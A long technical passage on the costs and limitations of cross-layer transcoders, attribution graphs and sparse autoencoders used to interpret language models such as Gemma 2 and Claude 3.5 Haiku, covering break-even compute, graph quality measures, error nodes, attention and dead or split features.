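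Cheap descriptions also have limits. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences from the descriptions, a significant fraction of the descriptions produced sentences that did not activate the feature. For some features, the text that activates them also reveals little about what they do. One feature was active on unrelated punctuation and function words, and its role became clear only from the tokens it promoted, such as "she" and "her".

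### Break-even in computing time

For Gemma-2-2B, making an attribution graph of a 50-token prompt takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training the cross-layer transcoder takes as much computation as making roughly 290,000 of these graphs. If fewer are made, training accounts for most of the total computation.

| Graphs from one CLT | Training time per graph, at 210 H100-hours | At 1,400 H100-hours |
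|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 hours | 14 hours |
| 1,000 | 13 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 7,000 | 1.8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 290,000 | 2.6 seconds | 17 seconds |

Lindsey and colleagues reported about 7,000 graphs for Neuronpedia, and these did not all use the same dictionary. A single dictionary is unlikely to be used for 290,000 graphs soon unless automated searches make most of them.

Whether the training saves computation depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. Testing every neuron by activation patching is the alternative that takes the most computation. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons in each of its 26 layers, or about 240,000 in total, according to Google's published configuration. A 50-token prompt therefore has 12 million neuron-token pairs, and each pair needs its own run of the model. Patching them all takes 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per prompt, so training the CLT saves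 computation after about 120 prompts.

This comparison is too favorable to the CLT. A patch can only change activations in later layers and at the same or later tokens, so all other activations can be reused from the original run. This cuts the patching work to about a quarter and raises the break-even point to about 490 prompts. Few researchers would also test every neuron, since attribution patching can find the promising ones.

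Attribution patching on neurons takes three passes, or about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for the same prompt, which is roughly 1,700 times fewer than an attribution graph requires. This makes c smaller than q in the formula F/(c − q), so training the CLT never saves computing time overall. A researcher could also see how neurons affect one another by building a graph of the 5,000 most important ones, with one backward pass for each. This would take about as long as building a graph of 5,000 features and would need no training.

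### Break-even in hours of reading

The CLT is therefore justified only if people find features easier to understand than neurons. If they do, the working time saved could easily be worth more than the cost of training. The table shows this comparison for Gemma-2-2B, assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour, a researcher costs $60 an hour, and using features instead of neurons saves one hour per graph.

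| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $630 | $4,200 |
| Five small trial runs | $130 | $840 |
| Feature descriptions | $570 | $11,900 |
| Total | $1,330 | $16,940 |
| Graphs needed to recover the cost | about 22 | about 280 |

The low estimate uses 210 H100-hours and GPT-4o mini, and the high one uses 1,400 H100-hours and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither includes the cost of storage or of writing the training software. At the same hourly rate, 500 hours of an engineer's work on the software would add $30,000, and it would take another 500 graphs to justify that cost. Open libraries such as CLT-Forge therefore matter at least as much to a small group as cheaper GPUs.

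The hour saved per graph is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If features saved only six minutes, the researcher would need ten times as many graphs to justify the training. If the researcher could not get an answer without them, a few dozen graphs might be enough. The number needed is somewhere between dozens and thousands in these cases, far below the 290,000 calculated from computing time alone.

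### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders at the same cost

A PLT feature has only two vectors, so in a model with L layers, a CLT feature has (L + 3)/4 times as many weights on average:

| Layers | Weights per feature, CLT relative to PLT |
|---|---|
| 17 | 5 |
| 26 | 7.25 |
| 64 | 16.75 |

A fair comparison at equal training compute therefore gives the PLTs many more features. For Gemma-2-2B, it would compare a CLT with 2 million features to PLTs with 14.5 million.

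Ameisen and colleagues report that, at a fixed training cost, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on some measures and about equally well on others. They conclude that CLTs are at least as cost-effective as PLTs, and probably more so.

The shorter paths in CLT graphs are a separate result, because that comparison used equal numbers of features rather than equal training cost. With MLPs in 17 of the model's 18 layers, the CLT had about five times as many weights as the PLTs. PLTs with five times as many features might have narrowed the difference or produced even more repeated features.

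The result at equal training compute may not hold for deeper models either. In a 64-layer model, one CLT feature has to replace nearly 17 PLT features to justify its compute. Some concepts may persist through that many layers, but a feature for a brief intermediate step gains little from decoders that write to 60 later layers.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained per-layer transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3 but cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They describe dictionaries that span several layers as needing much more compute to train. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they found that CLTs give sparser graphs.

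They also improved both kinds of transcoder by adding a skip connection, a matrix that maps the MLP's input linearly to the output. The features then don't have to describe the part of the MLP that behaves linearly. For a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, these matrices would add only about 140 million weights in total, 0.2% of the number in the CLT described above. Transcoders with skip connections needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence in a graph.

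### Skipping the inactive features

Most of the computation in CLT training multiplies decoder weights by zero, because nearly all features are inactive on any token. Sparse kernels, which are GPU programs that fetch only the decoder vectors of the active features, avoid this. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels and more efficient communication could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For Gemma-2-2B, the maximum factor is 13, which would cut training from 210 H100-hours to about 16 and the equivalent number of graphs from 290,000 to about 22,000.

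They hadn't built these kernels, and warned that using them would make the network more likely to limit the speed. The usual way of training JumpReLU thresholds is a further complication, because it sends gradients to inactive features too.

McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, so the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than with its square as in a plain implementation. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they had to split the decoders over many devices.

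Draye and colleagues built a version that switches between the two methods during training. Early on, many features are active, and ordinary dense multiplication is faster. In the Llama run, the number of active features had fallen below 100 by a third of the way through. For dictionaries of that size, the sparse method is faster below about 100 active features.

When 100 of 65,536 features are active, the sparse method does less than one five-hundredth of the dense method's multiplications but takes about as long, because GPUs multiply large blocks of numbers much faster than they fetch scattered vectors from memory. The estimated 16 H100-hours is therefore a lower limit, and real training will probably take longer.

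McDougall and colleagues saved more time by starting from SAEs and transcoders they had already trained for single layers. Simply joining these together would give many features for the same concept, so they

1. go through the layers from first to last, choosing features from each;
2. compare the decoder vector of each chosen feature with the encoder vectors of features in later layers;
3. exclude the later features that match it most closely;
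4. train the combined dictionary, starting with a high target for the number of active features and lowering it over 50,000 steps.

The decoder vectors of one multi-layer dictionary stayed fairly close to their starting values during training, which suggests that the single-layer features were already good approximations. A laboratory that needs single-layer dictionaries anyway will therefore already have done part of the computation for the CLT.

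### How long a dictionary stays useful

Public releases let many groups share one dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because the cost of training a comprehensive suite was limiting research outside industry. If ten groups each wanted 50 graphs from the same model, none would alone reach the high estimate of 280 graphs needed to justify training, but together they would make 500. Sharing also spreads the cost of labels and software. It only works for models with public weights, so outside researchers can't use a dictionary for Claude in the same way.

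Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning (further training) a base model, which was trained only to predict text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a dictionary made for the base model may not fit the chat model. Lieberum and colleagues tested this with the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B. They trained new SAEs on the chat model at three layers and had it write 1,024 responses. They then replaced the model's activations on these responses with reconstructions and measured how much worse it predicted the text.

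The base model's SAEs did almost as little damage as the ones trained on the chat model, consistent with earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, but their reconstruction errors were less encouraging. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a dictionary trained on the base model would work for most questions but miss the new features, which a researcher may need when studying why the chat model refuses certain requests.

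These results are for SAEs. Fine-tuning can change an MLP's weights even when the activations look similar, so a CLT may not transfer even when an SAE does.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues adapted the base dictionaries to the chat models instead of training new ones. They collected prompts from public chat datasets, had the chat models answer them, and continued training the dictionaries on these conversations. Training converged faster this way, and researchers can compare the adapted SAEs directly with the originals, so many labels may remain usable. If, for illustration, each update took a tenth of the original training, a dictionary and four updates would take 1.4F instead of 5F. A saving like this would matter for models that change often.

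A new generation of models usually needs a new dictionary. Gemma 3 has different weights and layer sizes from Gemma 2, and Google released a new suite for it less than 17 months after the first. Users would need to make about 17 graphs a month to reach 280 in that time. Researchers can still study Gemma 2 after its successor appears, and findings about general mechanisms may hold for newer models. But they can't use the old dictionary to explain the current model's behaviour.

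### The cost for larger models

According to the two estimates for Gemma 2, the CLT for the 9B model takes 18 times as much computation as the one for the 2B model, although the model is only about 3.5 times as large. Three factors account for this:

- 2.5 times as many features;
- 3 times as many training tokens;
- about 2.4 times as many weights per feature, because the model has 42 layers instead of 26 and a wider residual stream.

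If the same pattern continued, a model ten times as large would need about 200 times the computation. But Ameisen and colleagues chose the numbers of features and tokens, so two data points don't establish a scaling law. Sparse kernels would also reduce the effect of the extra layers.

The main unknown is how many features a larger model needs. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so a dictionary with ten times as many features takes nearly a hundred times the computation. They call these settings rough guesses based on earlier experiments. Even for one model, researchers have no agreed measure of when a dictionary is large enough.

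Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and their largest training run on that model used about 16 billion tokens. These are 15 and 16 times the numbers in the estimate for Gemma-2-2B. If the two models had the same width and number of layers, the run would have taken 240 times the computation, or about 50,000 H100-hours. Haiku is probably larger, so the real figure is probably higher.

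At $3 an hour, 50,000 hours cost $150,000. If each graph saves a researcher an hour worth $60, it takes 2,500 graphs to recover the cost. If a company can't share its model's weights, its own staff would have to make nearly all of those graphs before a newer model replaces the one they are studying.

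## What the replacement model leaves out

Transcoders trained so far reproduce most of what a model's MLPs compute. How much is missing depends on the measure, since some measures count every error and others count only errors that affected the output. The replacement model also leaves out why the original model attended to particular tokens and which features it kept inactive, and no common measure counts these omissions.

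### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | Squared error of the reconstruction, usually divided by the variance of the MLP outputs | 0 |
| L0 | Average number of features active per token | Low |
| Completeness score | Share of the input to each node that comes from features and tokens, not error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes | 1 |
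| Replacement score | Share of the influence from tokens to output that passes through features only | 1 |

Reconstruction error measures how closely the replacement model copies every MLP output, including outputs that had no effect on the prediction. L0 is the number of active features, and lowering it usually increases the reconstruction error.

Completeness and replacement are properties of an attribution graph, so they reflect only errors that influenced the output. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced both, describe completeness as giving partial credit and replacement as rewarding complete explanations. Suppose every node on a path gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is then 0.8 however long the path is, while the replacement score for a path of n steps is 0.8ⁿ, or 0.64 for two steps, 0.41 for four and 0.17 for eight.

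### Scores of published transcoders

The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, a normalized error of about 11.5%, and an L0 of 88, or about five active features per layer. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7%, and an L0 of 235. Its error was nearly twice as high even though it used 2.7 times as many features per token.

The graph scores of Ameisen and colleagues improved as they added features, but with diminishing returns. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped most. They illustrate this with the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

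| 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These are scores for one example, not averages. The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On the capitals prompt described earlier, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the published replacement scores. The lengths come from a different prompt, so the match is partly luck. But the match suggests the CLT scores higher here mainly because its paths pass fewer error nodes, and only slightly because it reconstructs each step better.

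CLTs trained with CLT-Forge, the open library by Draye and colleagues, reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They explained 70% to 80% of the variance, a normalized error of 20% to 30%. That is at least about twice the error of the CLT for the 18-layer model, but their graph scores were better than those of that model's example. This shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to graph scores across models, but not that CLT-Forge's transcoders are better, because the models and prompts differ.

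Even on a single model, lower error doesn't always give a better graph:

- In their review for five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the error of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 but did not raise their replacement scores. They suspect that the connections carry errors from earlier layers forward. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, skip connections did seem to help somewhat.
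- *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares an ordinary SAE with a nested variant on 300 conversations. The variant had a slightly higher error (0.167 against 0.162) but the best completeness and replacement scores.
- *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a CLT whose layers share one budget of active features. With 360 features per token, it scored 0.04 higher on replacement than a version with a fixed budget for each layer, but only 0.008 higher on completeness.

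Draye and colleagues tried training directly for the replacement score, but the training was unstable and noisy, so reconstruction error remains the usual target.

Lindsey and colleagues report in their review that, for a graph of a given size, they got better scores by training a less sparse transcoder, with a higher L0, and pruning the graph afterwards. They estimate that L0 in training should be five to ten times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph.

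The diagrams in published case studies omit more than a reader would infer from the scores. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt, and they do not score the simplified diagrams.

### How often the outputs match

Running the full replacement model, which has no error terms, is a harder test than the graph scores because a single error anywhere can ruin the output. The best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

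That figure depends on how Ameisen and colleagues selected the prompts. They sampled ordinary text at random, but kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy cases, such as the last piece of a long word. When the original model gives a token a probability of 99%, the replacement model can be quite inaccurate and still rank that token first. The match rate on unselected text could therefore be well above 50%. Keeping only correct predictions may instead raise the match rate, because when the original model is wrong, its top token often leads so narrowly that a small error can change it.

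*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models store and retrieve facts about a user, reports a much higher figure. Its replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B (600 million parameters) matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features in each of 28 layers.

The two percentages are not comparable, for several reasons:

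- **Different tokens.** Mao and colleagues tested 50 prompts for each of three tasks, and one token per prompt, so 98.7% means 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ended with a fixed piece of formatting that narrowed the choice. In one task, the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and leaving a stored fact.
- **No filter for confidence.** They do not describe removing tokens that the model predicted with near certainty.
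- **Possibly a different kind of replacement model.** They do not state whether the test kept the error terms. If it did, as in a local replacement model, the outputs would match by construction.

The third difference could matter most. The average KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was only 0.0004. This means matching probabilities typically differed by about 3%, which is remarkably small after replacing 28 MLPs. Mao and colleagues use the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no features for memory content in the smallest model. The test can't support that conclusion if it included error terms.

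A match rate also doesn't capture changes in probability that leave the top token the same. Researchers therefore often measure the loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. One common score is the share of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss with the component removed and 100% is the original model's loss. Another is the equivalent pretraining compute, which is the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the modified one.

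The same result can look very different when measured as a percentage of loss recovered and as equivalent training compute. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0, removing its MLPs raises the loss to 10, and a replacement model has a loss of 3.15. The replacement recovers (10 − 3.15)/(10 − 3) = 98% of the loss. If loss falls in proportion to training compute to the power of −0.05, a loss 5% higher corresponds to training with 1.05^(−20) = 38% of the original's compute. A high percentage of loss recovered can therefore partly reflect how badly the model works with the component removed.

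### How small errors grow

An invented example shows how quickly errors can compound in the full replacement model. Each of 17 layers adds a new error equal to 2% of the stream and enlarges the error it receives by 10%. If all the errors point in the same direction, the total after 17 layers is

2% × (1.1¹⁷ − 1)/0.1 = 81%

If the layers passed errors on without enlarging them, the total error would be 34%. If the errors also pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel and the total would be about 8%. The total therefore depends heavily on how later layers respond to errors, which the average error per layer does not capture.

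Thresholds can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and would receive an input of 1.05 in the original stream. If earlier errors reduce the input to 0.98, the feature's value drops from 1.05 to zero. Every later feature that depends on it then loses that contribution, and some may fall below their own thresholds.

One remedy is end-to-end fine-tuning. The transcoders first learn to copy each layer's output, then train together to make the whole replacement model match the original's predictions. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that this reduced the KL divergence between the two models but, to their surprise, did not improve the replacement score. The transcoders probably learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the final prediction. But each layer's reconstruction can still differ from the real MLP output, and the attribution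 graph still needs error nodes to make up the difference.

The error terms of a local replacement model prevent reconstruction errors from compounding across layers, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these terms are specific to one input. They must be recomputed for each prompt and, unlike features, have no labels to reuse. Training the replacement model once and using it on many prompts therefore does not explain the part of the computation that the error terms contain.

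### Where a trace stops

A researcher who follows an attribution graph backwards from the output has to stop at an error node, because the node has no inputs and no interpretation.

Ameisen and colleagues call this unexplained part "dark matter". They attribute some of it to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. A larger dictionary reduces this part of the error, and on both of their models the error fell as the CLTs grew. A larger dictionary would not remove errors with other causes, such as the limits of the shared encoder discussed earlier.

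In the worst example given, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that finds and steals passwords, but scrambles the letters and capitals of most words. The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before the answer, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The graph therefore shows that the model moved towards a refusal, but not how it recognised the request as harmful.

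This is one prompt, but the failure has a general cause. Training minimises the average error over a large body of mostly ordinary text. If one token in 10,000 comes from scrambled text and the CLT reconstructs none of its MLP output, the average normalized error rises by only about 0.01 percentage points. Fixing such a failure would therefore barely lower the average error, and the failure is hard to detect from that average. The average graph scores that Ameisen and colleagues report also come from excerpts of ordinary text, so they give little information about prompts like this one. People who investigate attempts to get round a model's safeguards often work with this kind of unusual text.

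Error nodes are also a problem on more ordinary prompts. Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases there are too many of them to trace the important circuits, but they don't give a percentage.

Information is also lost after the graph is built, when a person labels the features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. The completeness and replacement scores don't measure this loss, because a feature counts as explained in both whether or not anyone understands it.

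### Why the model looked where it did

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as constants, so they can't show why a head attended to a particular token, even with a better transcoder.

To demonstrate this without reconstruction error, Ameisen and colleagues consider a two-layer model made only of attention, which has no MLPs to replace. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a model predicts "Sally" using an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. The head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but an attribution graph would show only that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit for "Sally". Earlier methods could explain the whole mechanism, so the team see this as a kind of regression. The graph for the same prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same gap.

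The gap matters more when nobody already knows the mechanism. In another example, the user asks Haiku when World War II ended and offers the answers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph attributes this mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

The team then investigated by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They may determine which option the model attends to, but the team say that this account involves significant conjecture. The model might instead mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use that mark to find the letter.

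Frozen attention also limits conclusions about what a model lacks. In Qwen-3 0.6B, Mao and colleagues found no detectable causal role for the features they had identified for extracting facts or answering from memory, yet the model answered 34% of the questions correctly. They limit their claim to the path through the MLPs because attention heads could be helping to extract or recall facts without appearing in the graph.

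### Adding attention to the graph

Explaining an attention pattern is harder than explaining an MLP because it depends on two tokens at once. Before softmax, a head's score for attending from token i to token j is

xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the streams at the two tokens and W_QK is a fixed matrix. Each stream is a sum of contributions from features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. With 100 features at each token, that makes 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of tokens, counting each token with itself, so each head has about 13 million terms. Several heads may also share one job, in which case studying them separately can be misleading.

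One way to reduce the number of terms is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to fewer tokens. The researchers trained CLTs for the original and sparse models and compared ten pruned graphs from four simple tasks. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attention effects behind an edge. In one case, it needed five heads where the original needed more than forty. But these graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may solve the same task differently. The method is more useful to developers who are willing to use the sparse model than to researchers who have to explain an existing one.

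The alternative is to keep the model and train a replacement for its attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces attention with many simple heads, only a few active at a time. Combined with transcoders in a two-layer model, Lorsa recovered an induction circuit, the mechanism that ordinary attribution graphs miss. The model was too small to show more interesting behaviour.

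OpenMOSS, a research group, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia now offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. They have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one shows which features contributed most to its attention scores, alone or in pairs. This at least lets users find out from the graph why the model attended to a token. However, it requires a second set of trained components, which take more compute to train and add their own reconstruction errors.

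### Features that stayed off

An attribution graph contains only active features, but sometimes it matters that a feature stayed inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents facts about someone, part of the explanation is whatever kept those "can't answer" features inactive.

Suppose a feature receives 3 from the form of the question and −4 from a feature for a familiar name. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive, and the attribution graph omits both its node and the −4 edge that suppressed it. Even a cross-layer transcoder that reconstructed every MLP output perfectly could produce a graph without this suppression, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the output.

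Including all the inactive features is impractical. A dictionary with 2 million features has 100 million feature-token pairs on a 50-token prompt, compared with the 5,000 active ones in the earlier estimate. With one backward pass per pair, computing a graph would take about 14 hours instead of 2.6 seconds. Researchers can add a few inactive features they already suspect are relevant, but this requires a hypothesis in advance, which the graph is supposed to make unnecessary.

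Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin". They looked for features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works well when a researcher can think of a suitable contrast, but it brings back some of the work of activation patching, since every new question needs its own pair of prompts.

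Another proposed search, which is more automatic, would switch off each active feature in turn and record which inactive features become active. On the 50-token prompt, that would take about 5,000 forward passes, no more than the number of backward passes needed to build the graph. But if two features independently suppress a third, the third might stay off when only one of them is switched off, so the search could miss it.

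## Dead, split and absorbed features

A trained dictionary can contain features that never activate and features that cover fewer cases than their labels suggest. Both faults increase the work needed to get useful answers, and both can occur even when reconstruction error is low.

### When a feature counts as dead

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any token in a sample of 10 million. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, also used a 10-million-token window for its SAEs on GPT-4.

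A rare feature can look dead if the window is too small. A working feature that activates on average once every 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in a window of 10 million tokens.

Features that die tend to stay dead because of how training works. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Suppose a feature's input is well below zero on some token, so that ReLU sets its value to zero:

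1. A small change to the feature's encoder weights leaves the value at zero, so these weights have no gradient.
2. The reconstruction contains the feature's direction multiplied by zero, so changing the direction has no effect either.
3. The sparsity penalty on a value of zero stays at zero.

If a feature's input is never positive, its own weights don't change. It can recover only if something outside it changes, such as a bias that all features share. With TopK, a feature can also die with a positive input if it never ranks among the k highest. It can recover if the inputs of higher-ranked features fall.

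### Paying for features that never activate

If training a dictionary of M features costs F and a share p of them is dead, then

training cost per usable feature = F/M × 1/(1 − p)

The table applies this formula to the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Features | Dead | Usable features | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.54 |
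| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.86 |

With 65% of features dead, training took nearly three times as much compute per usable feature as it would have with none dead. The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one but only 4.3 times as many usable ones.

Dead features raise the training cost per usable feature but not the description cost, since nobody needs to describe a dead feature. The CLT for Gemma-2-2B has 2 million features and an estimated training cost of $630. If 65% of its features were dead, training would cost $0.90 per thousand usable features instead of $0.32. Describing and checking a thousand usable features with GPT-4o mini would still cost about $0.29.

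### Reviving dead features

An early remedy is resampling. Every so often, the researcher gives dead features new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Other methods leave the weights in place and add a term to the loss that gives dead features a gradient. Gao and colleagues' version, called AuxK, works as follows:

1. Mark every feature that has not activated for 10 million tokens.
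2. Compute the error x − x̂ that the SAE leaves on the current input.
3. Reconstruct this error from the marked features with the highest inputs, typically 512 of them.
4. Add the squared error of that second reconstruction to the loss, with a small weight of about 1/32.

This pushes dead features towards whatever the working ones miss, and it adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also started each feature's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, so that the feature at first responds to the direction it writes.

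Without such remedies, up to 90% of the features died in their tests. With both, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. If 90% of features are dead, training takes 10 times as much compute per usable feature as it would with no dead features and no remedies. With 7% dead and the 10% extra compute that the remedies need, it takes 1.18 times as much. This comparison is rough because the 90% may come from an SAE of a different size, but the remedies clearly save far more compute than they use.

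### Features that are dead before training starts

These remedies don't work equally well on every kind of network. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. The paper's lay summary gives death rates of 50% to 95% for many networks, especially in biology and vision.

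They trace the difference to activation outliers, a few entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant on every input. Let μ be the average activation and w a feature's encoder vector. Before training, when the biases are zero, the feature's input is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that entry has a constant term of 10 and is always active, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 has a constant term of −10 and never activates.

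The strength of the effect depends on the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ contains the standard deviation of each entry. A researcher can measure γ before training an SAE. For randomly chosen encoder vectors, Simon and colleagues derived the share of features that ReLU keeps inactive on a sample of inputs:

share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C depends on the number of inputs and is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. A similar formula covers TopK. The table shows what the two formulas give for an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 features.

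| γ | Dead with ReLU alone | Dead with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 (about the value for AlphaFold3) | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99% |

The share of dead features under ReLU never exceeds half, because only about half of all random vectors point away from μ. On every input, TopK selects the features that point most directly towards μ, so the rest never activate.

Simon and colleagues tested γ on 454 combinations of model and layer. In untrained SAEs, its rank correlation with the share of dead features was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. Training can revive features, but those that ReLU keeps inactive can't recover until the shared bias learns μ. In experiments on artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the features were still dead after 2 million training steps. AuxK doesn't solve this because it also applies ReLU first, so features with negative inputs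 get no gradient.

The fix is to set the bias before training to the average activation or the geometric median, a kind of average that outliers affect less. This removes the constant term and adds no computation per query. For AlphaFold3, the share of features dead at the start fell from 98% to under 5%. For ESM3, a protein model, an SAE with 2,048 features and this fix captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an SAE with 8,192 features and no fix.

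The paper reports that the fix did not eliminate dead features in Evo1, a DNA model, although the lay summary states that it did so in every model tested. Four of the 4,096 directions in Evo1's activations contain 99% of the variance, so TopK can only ever select a few of the features. About 58% of features were still dead after training. Rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally solved the problem.

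For language models, outliers are probably not the main cause of dead features. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model in their study. They note that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can also kill features, and that their formulas don't cover these causes. Either could have contributed to the 65% of features that were dead for Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can't measure that model's γ.

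### One concept, many features

A feature can also be active but too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, although each prompt had features that promoted the word. This is feature splitting, in which several features together cover one concept. The features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

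Suppose the activation in each of twelve contexts is d + 0.5cᵢ, where d stands for "say 'during'" and cᵢ for what is specific to context i. The vectors d and c₁, …, c₁₂ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

| Dictionary | Features | Error | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only d | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| One feature for each d + 0.5cᵢ | 12 | 0% | 1 |
| d and every cᵢ separately | 13 | 0% | 2 |

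The dictionary with twelve features has the best scores, with no error and only one active feature per token. But a researcher who asks what makes the model say "during" will find a feature that covers only one context in twelve. The dictionary that contains only d is more useful for this question, despite its 20% error. The one with thirteen features would be useful for both general and specific questions, but its sparsity penalty is higher because it needs two active features per token.

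Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary, which could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, but reveal nothing about what different activations have in common.

Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs on GPT-2 Small generally contained better features for answering general questions. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. However, they used each feature's value before TopK was applied, so a feature could do well even on texts where it would have been inactive and therefore missing from a graph.

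Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and a researcher can combine them when the difference doesn't matter. When a concept splits into dozens of features, combining them by hand into supernodes takes much longer, and different prompts may activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a smaller CLT might split concepts less, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

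### General features with holes

Absorption is harder to notice. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Someone reading texts that activate it would see many American cities and label it "U.S. cities", without noticing the two that are missing.

The sparsity penalty favors such holes, as in the earlier example of pigs and mammals. Suppose the activation for New York is u + n, where u and n are perpendicular unit vectors representing "U.S. city" and "New York".

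- With separate features for u and n, both are active with value 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ.
- With a single feature in the direction of u + n, only that feature is active, with value √2, and the penalty is 1.41λ.

Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower loss if the city feature stays inactive on New York. A one-layer encoder can keep the feature inactive there by using u − n as its encoder vector, which makes the feature's input 1 for other cities and 0 for New York.

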